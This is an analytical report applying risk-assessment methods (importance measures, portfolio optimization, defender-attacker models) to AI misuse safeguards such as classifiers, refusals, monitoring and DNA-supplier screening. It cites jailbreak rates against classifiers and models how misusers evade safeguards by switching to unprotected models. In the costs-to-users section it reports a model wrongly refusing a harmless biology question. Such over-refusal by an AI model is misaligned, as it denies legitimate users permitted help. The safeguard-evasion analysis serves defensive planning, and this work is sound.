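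The list fails because the three safeguards are substitutes for one another and because purchases can't be divided. Either problem alone would make it fail. If the safeguards weren't substitutes, the three together would lower the risk by 33.3 percent, still less than W would. If the W project were divisible, the leftover unit would pay for a quarter of it and bring the total reduction to 29.1 percent, but the best mix would then be one company safeguard and three quarters of the W project, for a reduction of 40.1 percent.

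Recalculating the list after each purchase doesn't help if purchases are indivisible. Once the first unit has gone to R, the W project offers the better return, but the remaining 3 units aren't enough to fund it.

*Value of Information in Portfolio Decision Analysis* compares strategies for choosing projects, including funding them in order of expected value divided by cost. This strategy works well when projects are independent and each is small relative to the budget, since little money is then left over. A company choosing among a few large safeguards can't count on either condition.

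### Comparing whole portfolios

Portfolio optimization compares complete sets of purchases. Each proposal has a decision variable b, which is 1 if the proposal is in the portfolio and 0 if it isn't. With n proposals that cost c₁ to cₙ, the task is to

minimise P(harm), given the choices b₁, …, bₙ,

subject to b₁c₁ + … + bₙcₙ ≤ budget.

Four proposals make only 16 portfolios, so the company can calculate the risk for every one. The table shows the best result for each budget.

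| Budget | Best portfolio | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any one company safeguard | 11.1% |
| 2 | Any two | 16.6% |
| 3 | R, C and M | 19.4% |
| 4 | W | 38.3% |
| 5 | W and any one company safeguard | 49.7% |
| 6 | W and any two | 55.4% |
| 7 | All four proposals | 58.2% |

The best portfolio changes completely when the budget rises from 3 to 4 units, and no ranked list can reproduce that change. A company that has 3 units now and expects another next year therefore has a reason to wait, although it would go without the 19.4 percent reduction in the meantime.

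One portfolio dominates another if it costs no more, leaves no more risk and is better in at least one of these respects. If halving W cost 3 units, for example, it would dominate buying all three company safeguards. A decision-maker needs to consider only the undominated portfolios, whatever the budget.

*Bayesian approach for safety barrier portfolio optimization* (Mancuso, Compare and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method with the airlock of a CANDU nuclear plant. The airlock keeps the pressure inside the reactor vault lower than outside, so that contaminants don't escape. The model includes nine basic failures. One of them, the failure of a valve that equalises the pressure, has a probability of 0.0001 and can be made less likely in two ways.

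| Action | Annual cost | Valve failure probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration test | 30 | 0.00001 |
| Sensor | 40 | 0.000001 |
| Both | 60 | 0.00000001 |

Buying both valve actions costs 10 less than the sum of their separate prices and lowers the failure probability by a factor of 10,000, although their separate factors multiply to only 1,000. A single importance score for the valve can't represent these choices, so RRW ranks the valve first without showing which action to buy. The tank ranks second, but its only remedy is so expensive that several cheap actions elsewhere might reduce risk more.

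Mancuso and colleagues instead use an algorithm that searches the combinations of safety measures within the budget. Their journal article on the airlock, *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for reducing risks in nuclear systems* (2017), reports that at different cost levels this approach gives "considerably lower residual risk" than selection by importance measures.

The two methods can also give similar results. Losoi's bachelor's thesis, *Optimal Risk Reduction Portfolios in Fault Tree Analysis* (2013), studies a reactor's heat removal system with 31 components and 147 minimal cut sets. An operator can back up any component with an identical one, and every backup costs the same. Backing up the best single component lowers the system's failure probability to 47 percent of its original value. Backing up six lowers it to 9 percent, and backing up all 31 only to 7 percent. The best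 order for buying backups roughly follows the FV ranking. However, a ranked list is much less likely to fail when costs are equal, and Losoi describes the data as representative rather than exact.

Losoi also uses the rare-event approximation, which lets standard software solve the problem for all 32 budget levels in about seven seconds. AI safeguards may fail too often for that approximation to be accurate. If a company has no more than about 20 proposals, it can instead calculate the exact risk of every portfolio, since there are at most about a million.

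### Robust choices when probabilities are ranges

The best portfolio may depend on a probability that nobody knows well. Toppila and Salo (2017), in *Selection of risk reduction portfolios under interval-valued probabilities*, adapt dominance to this case. One affordable portfolio dominates another if it reduces risk at least as much for every possible set of probabilities, and more for some. They then count how many of the undominated portfolios contain each improvement. An improvement that appears in all of them is a robust choice, because every affordable portfolio without it is dominated.

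Suppose W could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.095, while the other probabilities in the example are known exactly. With a budget of 4, two portfolios are undominated: halving W alone, and halving R, C and M together. Halving W is better if W is above about 0.026, and the other portfolio is better below that. The two portfolios have no safeguards in common, so there is no robust choice.

With a budget of 6, every undominated portfolio combines W with two of the three company safeguards. W is therefore a robust choice, even though its true probability might be 0.005, which would make its FV only a third of each company safeguard's. The decision-makers can fund the W project without settling their disagreement about the probability.

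When no choice is robust, another option is to minimise the largest possible regret, an approach Losoi attributes to Feizollahi and Modarres. With the budget of 4, choosing W would forgo a further reduction of 0.0002 in the probability of harm if W's probability is 0.005, while choosing the three safeguards would forgo 0.0007 if W's probability is 0.095. This rule therefore favours W.

Losoi tested the robust approach on the heat removal system, with enough money to back up ten components. Random draws from the probability ranges gave 4,000 versions of the problem, with 97 different best portfolios. The most common one was best in fewer than 18 percent of the draws. Yet four components were in all 97 portfolios and 13 were in none, so the uncertainty affected only the other 14. (Sampling can miss some undominated portfolios. Toppila and Salo also give an exact method.)

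One of the four robust components ranked only sixth by FV, below two that weren't robust. This is probably because it is a single point of failure, so no other purchase reduces the value of backing it up. The two non-robust components mostly cause failures in combination with components that every portfolio already backs up.

### Importance and acceptable risk

Sometimes the only decision is whether to accept a risk. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They note that frontier AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what models can do rather than for risk. But suppose a regulator allowed a model to be released only if the probability of harm per serious attempt was below some limit, L.

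Borgonovo and Cillo (2017), in *Deciding with Thresholds*, propose a measure of whether an event could change such a decision. They call it decision worth. In the notation used earlier, where P is the current risk, P₁ and P₀ are the risks if the event is certain or impossible, and p is the event's probability, it can be written as

min(P, L) − [p × min(P₁, L) + (1 − p) × min(P₀, L)].

Accepting the system means taking the risk P, and the formula treats rejecting it as equivalent to a risk of L. The first term is the lower of these two risks. The bracket is the average risk if the regulator could learn, before deciding, whether the event will happen. If the regulator would make the same decision either way, the first term equals the bracket and the event's decision worth is zero. An analyst who already has the RAW and RRW scores can calculate P₁ as RAW × P and P₀ as P/RRW without running the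 model again.

The example tree has a probability of harm of 0.001285, so a regulator would reject the model if the limit were 0.0005 and accept it if the limit were 0.002.

| Basic event | FV | RAW | Decision worth, limit 0.0005 | Decision worth, limit 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K: remaining work | 1 | 10 | 0.00045 | 0.00109 |
| S: supplier screening fails | 1 | 5 | 0.00040 | 0.00089 |
| W: unprotected model | 0.77 | 15.6 | 0.00019 | 0.00090 |
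| C: classifier fails | 0.22 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.00019 |
| R: refusals fail | 0.22 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| M: monitoring fails | 0.22 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier passes both nuclear thresholds for importance, but improving it can't change the decision under the stricter limit, because even a perfect classifier would leave a risk of 0.001. Perfecting all three company safeguards wouldn't change the decision either, since W is also in every minimal path set that includes one of them. Borgonovo and Cillo cite a similar warning from the analyst Youngblood that the components with high importance scores may not include a complete path set.

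Under the looser limit, the classifier does matter, because losing it would raise the risk to 0.00385 and make the model unacceptable. Losing monitoring would raise the risk only to 0.00157.

Borgonovo and Cillo also calculate the "indifference probability", the value at which an event would tip the decision:

(L − P₀) / (P₁ − P₀).

To meet the limit of 0.0005 by changing only one event, the regulator would need W to fall from 0.05 to 0.010, K from 0.1 to 0.039, or S from 0.2 to 0.078. The regulator can then consider whether each reduction is feasible and what it would cost.

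In their coolant-leak model of the Advanced Test Reactor, Borgonovo and Cillo found that when the risk limit was below the current risk, only the failure of the third pump had any decision worth. Improving that pump would meet the limit only if it became perfectly reliable. Spending on any other single component would not make the design acceptable, however high its importance score. They recommend RRW instead for improving an existing plant when no yes-or-no decision depends on the result.

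The same reasoning applies when the main unknown is a failure rate rather than whether one particular failure will happen, as is usually the case for an AI company. With a limit of 0.001, the model is acceptable if W is 0.005 and unacceptable if W is 0.095, so a study of W could change the decision. A study of monitoring could not change it, because the risk exceeds the limit whether M is 0.3 or 0.7. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* that analysts can express the value of such information in money, which would let a company compare it with the price of the study.

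### The cost of AI safeguards

Budgeting for safeguards requires measurements of their drawbacks, and Anthropic has published some for its classifiers. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

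*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares four later systems. The table shows each system's compute use relative to the first, the share of real traffic it refused, and the number of serious jailbreaks found per million test queries.

| System | Computing cost | Traffic refused | Jailbreaks per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
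| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier first, larger one for flagged conversations | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity first, larger classifier for flagged conversations | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The third system dominates the first two because it is better on all three measures. The fourth is much cheaper than the third and let through the fewest jailbreaks, but it refuses more traffic, so neither dominates the other. The fourth system's advantage on jailbreaks is uncertain. Testers found only one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts over about 1,736 hours, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 28 per million attempts.

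Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing cost of the final system at about 1 percent for Claude Opus 4. A company that spends $1 billion a year running such a model would pay about $10 million more, compared with $237 million more at the original system's 23.7 percent. The announcement also describes the refusal rate of 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop from the original system, but that rate is only about a third lower than the 0.073 percent in the table. A company that assigns a cost to wrongful refusals should therefore check which baseline an improvement refers to.

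The cost of account monitoring depends largely on how many cases people must review. If a service handled 10 million exchanges a day and its classifier flagged 0.05 percent of them, reviewers would have 5,000 to read each day. At 100 per reviewer per day, that would take 50 people, not counting time off or the investigation of suspicious accounts. Halving false alarms could therefore free money for other safeguards.

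A company can reduce W by securing its model weights, the files needed to run a stolen model. In the earlier breakdown of W, theft of a closed model had a probability of 0.0206. If half of that came from this company's models, perfect security for its weights would lower the probability of harm by 15 percent. That is a larger reduction than the company would get from halving the classifier's failure rate, but it would need to know what both options cost before choosing.

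### Costs to users

A refusal rate of 0.05 percent is one exchange in 2,000, but the refusals don't fall evenly, because biologists are more likely than most people to ask harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes how a researcher asked models about preparing clinical samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and all four open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist scored the best open-model answers at 85 percent and Opus 5's at 75 percent. DeepSeek's complete answer cost 5 cents, and the refusal cost half that.

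This was one question with one judge, so it doesn't establish how often researchers meet such refusals. But it does illustrate how refusals can lose users time and work, which aren't included in a company's computing budget. Refusals may also send legitimate customers to open models, where the company can't monitor them.

In August 2026, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It kept the blocks on work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. The effect on C depends on how many dangerous requests the removed blocks would have stopped, so we can't tell from the 85 percent figure alone whether the change reduced protection.

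A portfolio analysis can include wrongful refusals by assigning them a monetary cost or treating them as a second objective. The second approach avoids pricing the time a biologist loses to a wrongful refusal, but leaves more undominated portfolios to choose from. *Fortifying Critical Infrastructure Networks with Multicriteria Portfolio Decision Analysis* (de la Barra, Salo and colleagues, 2025) uses several criteria in this way to select cost-efficient sets of railway switches to protect at Finnish stations.

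### Paying for safeguards outside the company

The company may not be able to buy the best improvement itself. In the example, halving the failure rate of supplier screening (S) would lower the probability of harm by 50 percent. If this also cost 4 units, it would be the best portfolio within the budget. But the suppliers would have to do the screening, and their customers might face higher prices and slower deliveries.

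A DNA supplier that screens orders carefully pays the full cost, while the public gets most of the benefit. The supplier may also lose orders to a competitor that doesn't screen. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic blocked them voluntarily, but Gounder points to gaps in DNA screening and federal rules, which an AI company can't close by itself.

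AI companies could help pay. If ten companies split the cost of 4 units equally, each would pay 0.4 units, less than half of what it would spend to halve its own classifier's failure rate. The improvement would reduce the risk from all their models, since every route to harm needs S. However, each company would get the same benefit if only the other nine paid. A legal requirement or a levy on all ten would solve that problem and let a regulator direct the money to the safeguard that prevents the most harm, whoever operates it.

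W is harder to fund because reducing it could mean fewer powerful open models, which would harm everyone who uses them legitimately. The biologist whose question Opus 5.5 refused got good answers from such models. If a regulator counted this harm and the cost of halving W rose from 4 units to 8, the risk reduction per unit would fall to 4.8 percent. The three company safeguards would then be the best purchase within the original budget, unless the suppliers could be paid to improve their screening.

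## Misusers who adapt to the safeguards

To score an event, an analyst changes that event's probability and holds all the others fixed. Every importance measure therefore implicitly assumes that the other probabilities wouldn't change in response. This assumption usually holds for equipment in a nuclear plant, where installing a better valve doesn't make the pump beside it more likely to fail. But a misuser who finds that a company has improved its classifier may look harder for a model without one, so lowering C can raise W.

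With everything else fixed, cutting C from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the example tree's probability of harm by 20 percent. But if the better classifier drove misusers to put more effort into finding an unprotected model, and W rose from 0.05 to just 0.063, the probability of harm would return to its original value of 0.001285.

Jackson and colleagues say that current risk frameworks can't represent all the interactions between the variables in AI risk, let alone adjust their own probabilities as conditions change.

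### Taking the easier route

The example tree does allow for some evasion. Its OR gate lets a misuser try both routes to useful help, so someone stopped by the company's safeguards may still find an unprotected model.

Suppose instead that each misuser has time for only one route and picks the one more likely to work. An unprotected model is available in 5 percent of attempts, while the company's three safeguards all fail in only 1.5 percent. Every misuser therefore looks for an unprotected model, and the probability of harm is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001. The table compares the effects of several improvements.

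| Improvement | Reduction if misusers can try both routes | Reduction if they take only the easier route |
|---|---|---|
| Cut C from 0.1 to 0.01 | 20% | 0% |
| Cut W from 0.05 to 0.015 | 54% | 70% |
| Cut W from 0.05 to 0.01 | 61% | 70% |
| Cut both C and W to 0.01 | 82% | 80% |

Improving the classifier alone achieves nothing, because no misusers were relying on the company's model. Cutting W helps until it reaches 0.015. Below that, misusers switch to the company's model because it is the easier route, so cutting W further doesn't help unless the company also improves its own safeguards.

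Which column applies depends on how easily misusers can try a route. Sending requests to a company's model takes little effort, so many misusers could try it first and look elsewhere if it refuses. The first column applies to them as long as W doesn't change. The second column applies to misusers who must commit early, perhaps because they have little time or fear that a failed attempt will expose them.

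### The CHOICE gate

Murray and colleagues include this kind of commitment in their method for modelling AI risk. Besides AND and OR gates, they use a CHOICE gate, in which any one of several steps is enough but taking one rules out the others. In their example, an attacker can send stolen data out over a network or have an insider carry it out, but after choosing one can't use the other because of the risk of exposure.

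A CHOICE gate needs a rule for how attackers choose. In the example tree, suppose a share q of misusers look for an unprotected model and the rest use the company's. Then

P(useful help) = q × 0.05 + (1 − q) × 0.015.

If q is one half, the result is 0.0325, about half of the OR gate's 0.06425. A CHOICE gate's probability never exceeds that of its easiest route, so replacing an OR gate with a CHOICE gate never raises the estimated risk.

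If q stays at one half, cutting C to 0.01 lowers the risk by 21 percent, much as before. But a better classifier might change q. If it led everyone who had used the company's model to look for an unprotected one instead, the probability of useful help would rise by 54 percent, from 0.0325 to 0.05, because misusers would have switched from a route that seldom worked to one that works more often.

It takes fewer switchers than that to cancel the benefit. If a share s of the company's misusers switch, the improvement breaks even when

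s × 0.05 + (1 − s) × 0.0015 = 0.015,

which gives s = 0.28. This backfire requires some misusers to have been on the worse route to begin with, probably because they hadn't thought of the alternative or didn't know how to find it. A refusal may be what prompts them to look.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

Analysts of terrorism argued about the same premise after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Many of them ranked targets with the formula

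Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence,

where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence*, argued that methods built on this formula may fail to direct money to where it reduces risk most.

One reason is that the formula leaves out correlations between its terms. Suppose terrorists attack target A on half of all days, and A's guards are absent on half of all days. The average threat and vulnerability are both 0.5, so their product is 0.25. But if the terrorists attack only when the guards are absent, they succeed on half of all days. Target B has an uncorrelated threat and vulnerability of 0.6 each, so its product of 0.36 is correct. The formula therefore ranks B above A, although A is at greater risk.

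In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a risk assessment that ranked 28 biological agents. Experts supplied probabilities for each choice a terrorist might make, such as the target and the agent, and an event tree combined them. The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the work at the department's request. In its response, the department quoted the council's view, from a draft of the review, that the probability of a terrorist's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input" (DHS, 2008).

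Five members of the review committee, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), report in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that the committee unanimously judged the assessment unsuitable for managing risk. They argue that the same method would have made the risk of the September 11 attacks look insignificant. Experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and to the choice of planes as weapons, and multiplying them would have produced an even smaller number.

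Unlikely attacks do have a low expected loss, but it is a mistake to multiply the probabilities of a plan's parts as if they were always independent. For a group with a 10 percent chance of choosing a certain target and a 10 percent chance of choosing a certain weapon, the chance of both is 1 percent if the choices are independent. It could be as high as 10 percent if the group picks that weapon because it suits that target.

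#### The defence

The department's response includes a defence by Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who extended it with three co-authors in a 2010 article. They accept that terrorists adapt and that attack probabilities are the hardest inputs to estimate. Their argument has four main premises:

- Experts can often judge which of two attacks is more likely, even if they can't give a reliable probability for either.
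- Analysts can estimate attack probabilities for a baseline of present defences and present terrorist aims.
- All probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, and in this respect terrorism is no different from earthquakes or machinery.
- When defences change, analysts must estimate the attack probabilities again.

DHS also commissioned a poll of seven leading risk analysts. Five agreed that probabilistic risk assessment and event trees are useful for analyzing terrorism risk. The other two, Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes, had reservations about using such methods alone but wanted to supplement them rather than replace them. The poll covered the methods in general, so it doesn't show that the 2006 assessment was sound, and some of the seven may not have been familiar with that assessment.

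The fourth premise matters most for importance measures. An analyst who calculates P₀ for the classifier assumes a large change in the defences but keeps the old value of W. So even by the standard of those who defend probabilistic methods, a safeguard's importance score is incomplete until someone has asked how misusers would respond.

#### The main counterexample

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) dispute the third premise because an attacker may know things the defender doesn't and may act on the defender's estimates.

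Their main example has two possible attacks, A and B. Everyone knows that A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6. The attacker can attempt only one and cares only about whether it succeeds. A successful attack would kill a million people if nobody prepared. The defender can prepare heavily for one attack, which reduces its deaths to 100,000, or lightly for both, which reduces the deaths from either to 200,000.

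A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender should prepare heavily for B. But suppose the attacker can first find out whether B would work. There is a 60 percent chance that it would, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker falls back on A, which works 30 percent of the time. Preparing heavily for B then saves

0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives

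on average, while preparing lightly for both saves

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

Following the conventional advice leads to 36,000 more deaths. The advice would be right if the research revealed little, for example if it could only move B's chance of success to 0.4 or 0.8 and A's to 0.25 or 0.35. The attacker would then choose B whatever the research showed.

If the defender does not know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization, which means choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss. The table applies this to their numbers and gives the expected deaths for each defence. In the last column, the attacker uses A if both attacks would work.

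| Defence | Attacker can learn nothing | Attacker learns whether B would work | Attacker learns whether each would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy for A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy for B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light for both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Light preparation for both attacks is never disastrous, while heavy preparation for B is best only against an ignorant attacker.

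In Brown and Cox's analysis, an attacker who can research both options has a 72 percent chance of success, compared with 60 percent for an attacker who can learn nothing. They still describe the first attacker as the least dangerous, because that attacker sometimes gives up. Their numbers don't support this, since calling off an attack that would have failed doesn't save any lives.

An OR gate for A and B also gives 72 percent, so an attacker who can test the options before committing does as well as one who can try both. For AI misuse, this is a reason to keep the OR gate where the misuser can test easily and safely.

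#### Misleading records and published rankings

Past data can mislead the defender too. In another invented example from Brown and Cox, elite attackers carried out nearly all the past type A attacks and ordinary attackers nearly all the type B attacks. Because 46 percent of the A attacks succeeded and only 11 percent of the B attacks did, A looks like the weakness to fix, but the gap may reflect the attackers' skill.

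| Attackers | Success rate of A | Success rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 50% | 91% |
| Ordinary | 5% | 10% |
| All | 46% | 11% |

B works about twice as often as A for both groups, so if the defender strengthens its protection against A and the attackers move to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. An AI company could make the same mistake with its incident records, where a route may look safe only because skilled misusers have had no reason to use it yet.

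Brown and Cox also show that a ranking of attacks can change what attackers do if they see it. If attackers see five attacks listed in order of likelihood and always pick the middle one, the attack ranked most likely never happens. If they instead trust the list and pick whichever attack the defender thinks most likely to succeed, even a random list will prove correct. An AI company that publishes its importance scores and failure probabilities, as an earlier section suggested, would have to consider that misusers can read them. It could give the full figures to a regulator and publish only a summary.

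Ezell replied that intelligence analysts obviously account for terrorists' knowledge, and that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't account for knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample can refute a general claim. Both answers are correct, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the conventional method goes wrong in practice.

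An evaluation of a US system for predicting political crises found that simple models nearly met the system's targets of 80 percent accuracy and 70 percent precision by mostly predicting that each country would go on as before. But a model that only projects the past forward misses every conflict that starts or ends. A misuse model that predicts misusers will go on as before could also look accurate until the company changed a safeguard.

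Both sides had a stake in the dispute. The department commissioned the defence of its own method, while Gerald Brown sat on the committee that criticised it and helped to devise one of the proposed replacements. The two sides also disagree less about practice than their tone implies. In their original article, Brown and Cox accept that decision trees or game trees can model what an attacker might learn, and Ezell and von Winterfeldt list decision trees and game theory among the useful tools.

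### Defender-attacker models

The replacement that Cox favoured in 2008 has two levels. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence with that response in mind. In symbols, the defender solves

minimise over defences x: [maximise over routes y: risk(x, y)].

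If misusers take the easier route, the risk to minimise in the example tree is S × K × max(W, R × C × M). The previous section gave invented prices for halving four of these probabilities: 1 unit each for R, C and M, and 4 units for W. The table shows how the best purchase changes.

| Budget | Best reduction with fixed probabilities | Best reduction against misusers who take the easier route |
|---|---|---|
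| 1 | 11.1% (one company safeguard) | 0% |
| 3 | 19.4% (all three) | 0% |
| 4 | 38.3% (W) | 50% (W) |
| 7 | 58.2% (all four) | 50% (W, with 3 units left over) |

The defender-attacker model ranks a safeguard by whether it lies on the misuser's best route. Even at 0.025, W is still the easier route, so buying the three company safeguards still has no benefit. Halving W a second time would bring it below 0.015 and make them useful again.

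Parnell and colleagues describe a three-level version in which the defender invests, the attacker sees the investments and responds, and the defender then limits the damage using what those investments provided. For an AI company, the third level might include closing accounts and warning suppliers. The value of monitoring in the model would then depend partly on what the company can do after a misuser has chosen a route.

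These models also predict what the attacker will do next. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments* (Brown, Carlyle and Wood, 2008) suggests using these predictions to direct intelligence gathering towards signs of the most likely and most deadly attacks. A company that strengthens its classifier could similarly decide in advance where to look for displaced misusers.

The weakness of a defender-attacker model is that it assumes an attacker who knows every probability and always picks the best option. Under that assumption, a company with 3 units to spend should buy nothing, which could be bad advice against real misusers.

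### Limits on adaptation

Many misusers are unskilled, badly informed or attached to one method. In Gray Swan's contests to break safeguards, about three quarters of participants never succeeded. People like these may not know a better route exists. The value of a company's safeguards depends heavily on how many misusers stay with its model. In the CHOICE version of the tree, if a fifth of misusers look for an unprotected model and nobody switches, cutting C to 0.01 lowers the risk by 49 percent. If four fifths look for one, the reduction is only 6 percent.

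A misuser who abandons one route loses time, has to learn another and may attract attention by asking around, so people who switch to a route should succeed less often than those who chose it from the start. If switching from the company's model gives misusers only a 2 percent chance of getting an unprotected one, instead of 5 percent, the better classifier still lowers the risk unless more than 73 percent of them switch. If the chance is below 1.5 percent, the classifier lowers the risk even if they all switch.

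Secrecy also helps, because misusers can't compare routes without knowing their chances of success. But it protects only partly, since misusers learn something from each refusal. In Brown and Cox's main counterexample, the attacker never sees the defender's analysis but still beats the conventional advice, having done some research.

Some adaptation favours the defender. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although more people would probably try if success were more likely. A lower chance of success should likewise discourage some people. If halving the failure rate of supplier screening (S) also discouraged a fifth of attempts, the expected number of harms per year would fall by 60 percent instead of 50. Similarly, Ezell and von Winterfeldt say that protecting airliners against shoulder-fired missiles would strongly deter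 terrorists from using them. Brown and Cox suggest revealing credible information about defences for this reason. A company can publicise how well its safeguards perform without revealing how they work.

A misuser who can't get past the company's safeguards can wait for a comparable open model. For hacking, that wait has recently been four to seven months. Better AI may also weaken the other limits, because a capable model can explain alternatives to someone who would not have thought of them.

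### Measuring movement between models

A company's safeguards may prevent harm or only move it elsewhere, depending on what people do after a refusal or a ban. The company sees only part of this. If a banned user doesn't come back, the company's records look the same whether the person gave up or moved to a competitor. A fall in detected misuse is therefore weak evidence that total misuse has fallen.

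The biologist in the previous section got answers from open models after Claude Opus 5.5 refused. That case shows how easily a legitimate user can switch models, but not how often misusers do, since they may want help that the open models can't give or be more afraid of exposure.

AI companies could learn more if several of them shared signs that identify banned accounts and counted how many of the banned users reappear at another company within, say, three months. That count would be a minimum, because it would miss anyone who ran an open model privately or successfully changed identity, but it could still be decisive. With the example's original numbers, it would be alarming if 40 percent of banned users had obtained an unprotected model, but not if they had only opened accounts with a competitor whose safeguards were equally strong.

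### Which scores survive

The table compares the original importance scores with scores for misusers who take only the easier route. For the second set, the analyst lets misusers choose a route again after each change.

| Basic event | FV, fixed | FV, adaptive | RAW, fixed | RAW, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K: remaining work | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| S: supplier screening fails | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
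| W: unprotected model | 0.77 | 0.70 | 15.6 | 20 |
| C: classifier fails | 0.22 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| R: refusals fail | 0.22 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| M: monitoring fails | 0.22 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

S and K keep their scores because they are chokepoints. Misusers still need the supplies and have to do the remaining work, whichever of the two sources of help they choose.

The company's safeguards lose all their FV, because misusers already prefer another route and perfecting any of these safeguards would only reinforce that preference. But the classifier keeps a RAW of 3.0, because if it failed completely, the company's model would give useful help in 15 percent of attempts and become the easier route. As with the more reliable classifier earlier, the company should concentrate on keeping it running. The usual formula for deriving RAW from FV does not work here, because the probability of harm no longer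 rises linearly with C. It stays constant until C reaches one third and then rises.

The refusals and the monitoring each have a RAW of 1.0, so the company could drop either one without raising the risk. Dropping both would double the probability of harm, because the classifier alone would let through 10 percent of attempts.

Even a chokepoint's score holds only if misusers can't adapt within the step and don't switch to a different kind of attack. If they can find out which suppliers don't screen, S rises and screening stops fewer attempts than the tree implies. Misusers whom suppliers turn away might also attempt an attack that needs no supplies. In the original tree, the safeguard would look like a complete success because the top event didn't occur, so a regulator also has to check whether the safeguard has shifted harm to attacks covered by another tree.
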